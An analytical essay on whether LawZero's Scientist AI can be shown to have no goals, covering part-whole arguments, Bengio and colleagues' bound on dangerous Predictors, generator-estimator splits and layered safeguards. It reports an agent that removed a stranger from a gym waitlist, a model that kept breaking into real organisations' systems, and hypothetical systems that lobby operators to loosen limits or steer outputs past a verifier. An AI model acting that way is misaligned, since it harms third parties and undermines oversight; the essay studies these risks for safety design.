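Restricting what a system can do can still make it much safer. A probability with two decimal places can take 101 values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A 500-word page, with each word chosen from 10,000 common ones, can carry up to 500 × log₂ 10,000, or about 6,600 bits. A system that can only output probabilities can therefore fit about a thousandth as much information into one answer, which leaves far less room for hidden instructions or a persuasive argument. It also has to wait for a person to act, and that person can refuse. However, the number of bits doesn't limit the size of the effect, since a single "yes" can lead to a missile launch if the question was whether to launch.

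The preference remains, and it takes effect again as soon as someone gives the system more to do. Developers have commercial reasons to do this.

Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach, Scientist AI, with earlier work on oracles, which they describe as trying to contain an already formed superintelligence. They would rather train the AI in isolation in a way that makes it "highly unlikely to develop preferences at all", while also keeping its affordances narrow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness would be enough to prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, but it proposes restricting both affordances and goal-directedness because "redundancy is essential in safety protocols". Agency comes in degrees, so a developer could believe that either of these had been removed when some of it remained.

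How much the redundancy helps depends on whether the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training leaves a harmful goal in the system and a 10% chance that the limits on its affordances fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. But a capable system with a harmful goal has a reason to look for gaps in those limits, for instance by persuading an operator to relax them. The limits may therefore be much less reliable than they would be for a system without goals. If a harmful goal raises their chance of failure to 50%, the chance of both is 2.5%, five times as high.

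## Whether goal-free parts make a goal-free whole

LawZero's safety argument is mainly about one part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, but a hospital would use the whole system. A system built around the Predictor could have goals even if the Predictor has none, and a part of the system could have goals even if the whole behaves neutrally.

In general, we can't infer whether a system has goals from whether its parts have them. A cat is alive, for example, although none of its atoms are. And in a tug of war between two equal teams, the rope stays where it is although everyone holding it wants it to move.

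Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. A machine weighs as much as all its parts, however someone assembles them. Wimsatt (2022), in *Aggregativity*, contrasts such properties with emergent ones, which depend on how the parts are organised. People can still explain emergent properties in this sense by describing the parts and their arrangement.

Whether a system has a goal depends on how its parts are organised. In the greenhouse example, the accurate network favoured no temperature, and a rule that picks the largest number could just as well find the longest river in a list. Someone who examined the two separately would find no goal in either, but connecting them creates a loop that works to overheat the greenhouse.

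### The Chinese room

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a whole can have a mental property that none of its parts has. The best-known dispute is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and passes other symbols back out. Unknown to him, the writing consists of stories and questions about them, and the symbols he passes out answer the questions as well as a native speaker would.

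One of Searle's example stories is about a man who is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If Searle were asked in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, he would answer "no" without knowing that the story involved a hamburger. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he would be running the program and understand nothing.

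A common objection, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so the system could not understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

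Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought these would be nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only has rules about which squiggle follows which. He also accused his critics of assuming what they needed to prove, since their only reason for saying the system understands is that it gives good answers.

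The inference from "he doesn't understand" to "no part of him understands" is generally weak. A sleeping man has no view about the acidity of his blood, but part of his nervous system monitors it and adjusts his breathing to keep it steady.

The rule is even less reliable for goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an earlier case from Alan Turing, who wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. The operator needn't know how to play chess, or even that strings such as "N-QB7" are moves in a game. Suppose an operator memorises the program and carries it out only for the hourly wage. The program still selects moves to counter the opponent's threats and improve the position, so it is directed at winning even though the person who contains it doesn't care who wins.

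Searle would probably not call this a real goal. He held that we say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature only because our tools extend our own purposes, and by the same reasoning the wish to win would be Turing's. That matters if the question is whether a machine literally wants anything, but the opponent faces the same moves either way.

Inspecting a system's parts is also a poor guide to what the whole can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine large enough for a person to walk into. The visitor would see only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz inferred that no machine could perceive. In 1984, David Cole reversed the thought experiment by supposing that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced somebody who understood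 English, and they would be wrong. An engineer who reads through a scaffold and finds nothing that looks like wanting could be wrong in the same way to conclude that the whole system has no goals.

### When the inference holds

A system can favour an outcome only if something in it, or something that shapes it, ranks its outputs by what they lead to. If no part does this alone, the ranking must come from the connections between parts, from the results of earlier outputs or from the inputs. Goal-free parts therefore make a goal-free whole if three conditions hold:

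1. No connection between parts selects an output because of the outcome it leads to.
2. No results of the system's outputs come back to change what it favours.
3. No input contains a goal for the system to adopt or imitate. This includes any text that one part writes for another.

Suppose a system meets all three and we swap two outcomes, so that the drug that used to cure patients now harms them. If somebody tells the system about the swap, its estimate of the drug's effects will change, as it should. But it will not start steering people away from the drug, because none of its rules ranks answers by their effects, and it receives neither the results of its answers nor any request for healthy patients.

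The conditions are about connections between parts, and the number of possible connections grows quickly. Six parts can have up to 30 one-way connections, and seven can have up to 42. Some connections run through people. If a drug company's employee asks the Predictor the same question in ten different wordings and keeps the highest answer, the employee is selecting by outcome, much as best-of-n sampling does.

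Few useful products would meet all three conditions, and Scientist AI is not meant to. Its guardrail selects answers by outcome, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor with its guardrail as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". So the system as designed has at least the goal of avoiding that harm. The designers claim that the system's goals are in code that people can read and audit, and that the Predictor adds no others.

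### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The most explicit argument for that claim is a theorem by Bengio and colleagues. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to inspect the system or shut it down. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of H by more than a set factor, compared with a system that withholds every answer. If the factor is 2 and the chance of H is 1 in 1,000 when the system never answers, a Predictor is dangerous when using it raises that chance above about 1 in 500.

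The theorem covers hidden goals only to the extent that they lead to the named harm, H. A Predictor that slightly favours one company's drug, for example, has a goal but may never contribute to H. A Predictor can also be dangerous without having any goal, if its accidental errors let H happen.

Training starts from a random network and involves chance throughout, so repeated runs would produce different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort the possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from those a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Predictors in the same band are about equally far off overall but make different mistakes.

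The bound uses two quantities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

chance that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

Suppose there are two bands, in which 1 and 3 in a million random networks are dangerous, and that training can raise either share at most a hundredfold. After training, at most 1 in 10,000 Predictors in one band and 3 in 10,000 in the other are dangerous. If training ends in the safer band 80% of the time, the overall chance is at most

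0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0003 = 0.00014.

The theorem uses the worse band for every case, which gives 100 × 0.000003 = 0.0003. The same averaging proves the theorem for any number of bands.

The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether C × R is small. If R is one in a million and C is a million, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. H might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

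They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's mistakes are rarely independent, because it uses the same weights for every query. If one Predictor in 1,000 had learned that flattery is harmless, that single error could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies. R would then be around 1 in 1,000 however many approvals the harm required. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful mistakes barely affect the loss.

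C should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. C could still be large by accident, for instance if the networks that learned fastest also tended to underestimate rare dangers.

Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. But even if engineers trained 3,000 Predictors and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are dangerous, and only if their search never missed one.

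The argument also assumes that the starting assumptions and the training data are neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to steer what the Predictor does, and that a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption is another inference from parts to a whole, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose the guardrail lets each released answer multiply the odds of H by 1.01. If the effects accumulate, 500 answers could multiply the odds by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, which would turn a risk of 1 in 1,000 into one of about 13%. Bengio and colleagues mention dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers as one solution. To keep the total factor below 2 over 500 answers, each could raise the odds by only about 0.14%.

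### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers a single Predictor with its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues exclude agentic scaffolds, meaning code that uses the Predictor to pursue a task. They also exclude misuse, such as using honest predictions to plan a crime.

Another exclusion is interaction between Predictors. Suppose two news services each use one to forecast trouble at the same bank. Customers stay calm after reading one worrying forecast but withdraw their money after reading two. If each guardrail evaluates its service's forecast as if the other service will publish nothing, both will approve the forecasts, and the bank will fail. This can happen even if neither Predictor has a goal and each correctly estimates what its own forecast would do alone.

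The theorem also doesn't cover harm from genuine ignorance. Its measure of danger is what a perfect reasoner could infer from the training data, so a hazard for which the data contained no evidence would not count against a Predictor. Queries that an attacker designs to confuse the Predictor are also left for later work.

These exclusions are reasonable for a theorem about one component, but they cover most of the ways a larger system can come to have goals or do harm. A company that put Scientist AI inside an agent would need a new argument for the agent.

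### A generator with an agenda

LawZero's design also relies on an inference in the other direction, that a part which may have goals is harmless if the whole is neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator judges them. They compare this to a long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier, and to a court judging charges that the police bring.

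Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. Finding its factors takes some searching, but if a prover offers 89 and 97, a verifier can multiply them and see that the number isn't prime. The prover's motives don't affect this check, because wrong factors won't multiply to 8,633 whatever the prover wants. A prover who wanted the verifier to believe that 8,633 was prime would have to withhold the factors, which the check can't prevent.

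Medical statements are harder to check than factors. The estimator cannot calculate for certain whether inflammation caused a patient's symptoms, so a generator could succeed by finding arguments that the estimator misjudges. The comparison with provers and verifiers is therefore most reassuring for questions where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

The type of output matters too. The generator's choice of arguments can't change a probability from a consistent estimator. But if the output is something the generator made, such as a molecule design, the estimator can only accept or reject it. Suppose the generator can make 1,000 designs and the estimator finds 50 of them safe. The generator still chooses which of those 50 designs to show people. If it favours a certain supplier, it can choose a design that needs that supplier's chemicals, and the whole system's output then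 serves the generator's goal. The scaffold could reduce this influence by asking for many designs and picking an approved one at random, but the generator could then propose mostly designs that suit the supplier.

Fornasiere and colleagues also expect the split to help if the estimator has a hidden preference, because the system has to put its reasoning into words. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that a network could in principle contain beliefs it never puts into words, or give coherent explanations while skewing the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the bound, rather than the explanations, to make that unlikely.

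### Checking each level

Using one AI to screen another also faces a more general objection. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that outside filters cannot reliably catch all harmful requests or answers. They argue that this limits Scientist AI's use as a guardrail.

One reply is that an impossibility result of this kind is about the worst case. A guardrail may stop most of the harm that real systems would do, even if some possible system could get past it, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

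Lu and Bengio (2026) take this view of Scientist AI in *AI Safety*, a short paper from September. They treat the Predictor as one model-level safeguard and call for system-level safeguards too, including limits on tools and permissions, independent checks, and monitoring. For example, if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. Other software then decides whether to allow the installation, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person, or fall back on something safer.

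Lu and Bengio describe the boundary of the system under review as relative. The system may be a model alone or an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails. Once engineers have checked and safeguarded it, it can become a component of a larger system, which needs its own check. Checking each level separately means nobody has to assume that safety at one level carries over to the next.

Lu and Bengio illustrate the two levels with a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the person at the front of the list. The man told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. They class the agent's choice of method as a failure of the model and the missing check as a failure of the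 system.

Better booking software would have protected the stranger's place, but it would also have hidden the agent's disposition towards strangers. A faulty setup can instead reveal such dispositions. In cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models, a configuration error connected the test machines to the public internet, and agents broke into real organisations' systems. Lu and Bengio report that an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. No one could have worked out from the faulty setup alone which model would stop.

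### How to state a no-goals claim

A claim that an AI has no goals can be tested if it specifies the component, the conditions of use, the sense of "goal", the range of inputs and the evidence. "It has no goals of its own" specifies almost none of these. The table below gives these details for Scientist AI.

| Element | For Scientist AI |
|---|---|
| Component | The Predictor, including predictions that average over the Explainer's statements |
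| Conditions of use | One stateless Predictor behind its guardrail, with openly stated and audited rules for releasing answers, no agentic scaffold and no training on the effects of its answers |
| Sense of "goal" | A preference for some outcomes over others that shapes its probabilities |
| Range of inputs | Questions about statements that are either true or false, excluding queries designed to confuse it |
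| Evidence | Arguments from the design of the training, and a theorem that limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor if C × R is small |

The claim is that the Predictor, used in this way and asked such questions, does not skew its probabilities to bring about any outcome. The evidence in the last row supports a narrower claim, because the theorem is about mistakes that lead to one named harm. It would not rule out a mild preference for a particular drug. To support the full claim, LawZero would also need tests on a trained Predictor, such as asking it the same question with different descriptions of how people will use the answer.

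A claim about a different part of the system would need different evidence.

| Boundary | Evidence that bears on it | What this evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How training scored the outputs; tests on many kinds of input; comparisons of separate training runs | Preferences that appear only on inputs nobody tried |
| One forward pass | Probes and interventions on activations; pairs of questions that differ only in what the answer will lead to | Preferences in the code around the network |
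| Sampling and search | Many complete runs from the same prompt; what the scorer measures and how the code selects | Goals that only other prompts bring out |
| Pipeline | The scaffold's code, permissions and logs; the same network in loops that use its answers in opposite ways | Behaviour that changes when the network recognises a test |
| Users and retraining | Records of the data behind each version and of how developers chose it; effects on users over time | Selection by buyers, which no developer records |

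Evidence for different boundaries also goes out of date at different times. If a company adds a web browser to the pipeline, it has to repeat the pipeline tests, but its earlier results about the weights still hold. If it retrains the network, it has to repeat nearly all of its tests.
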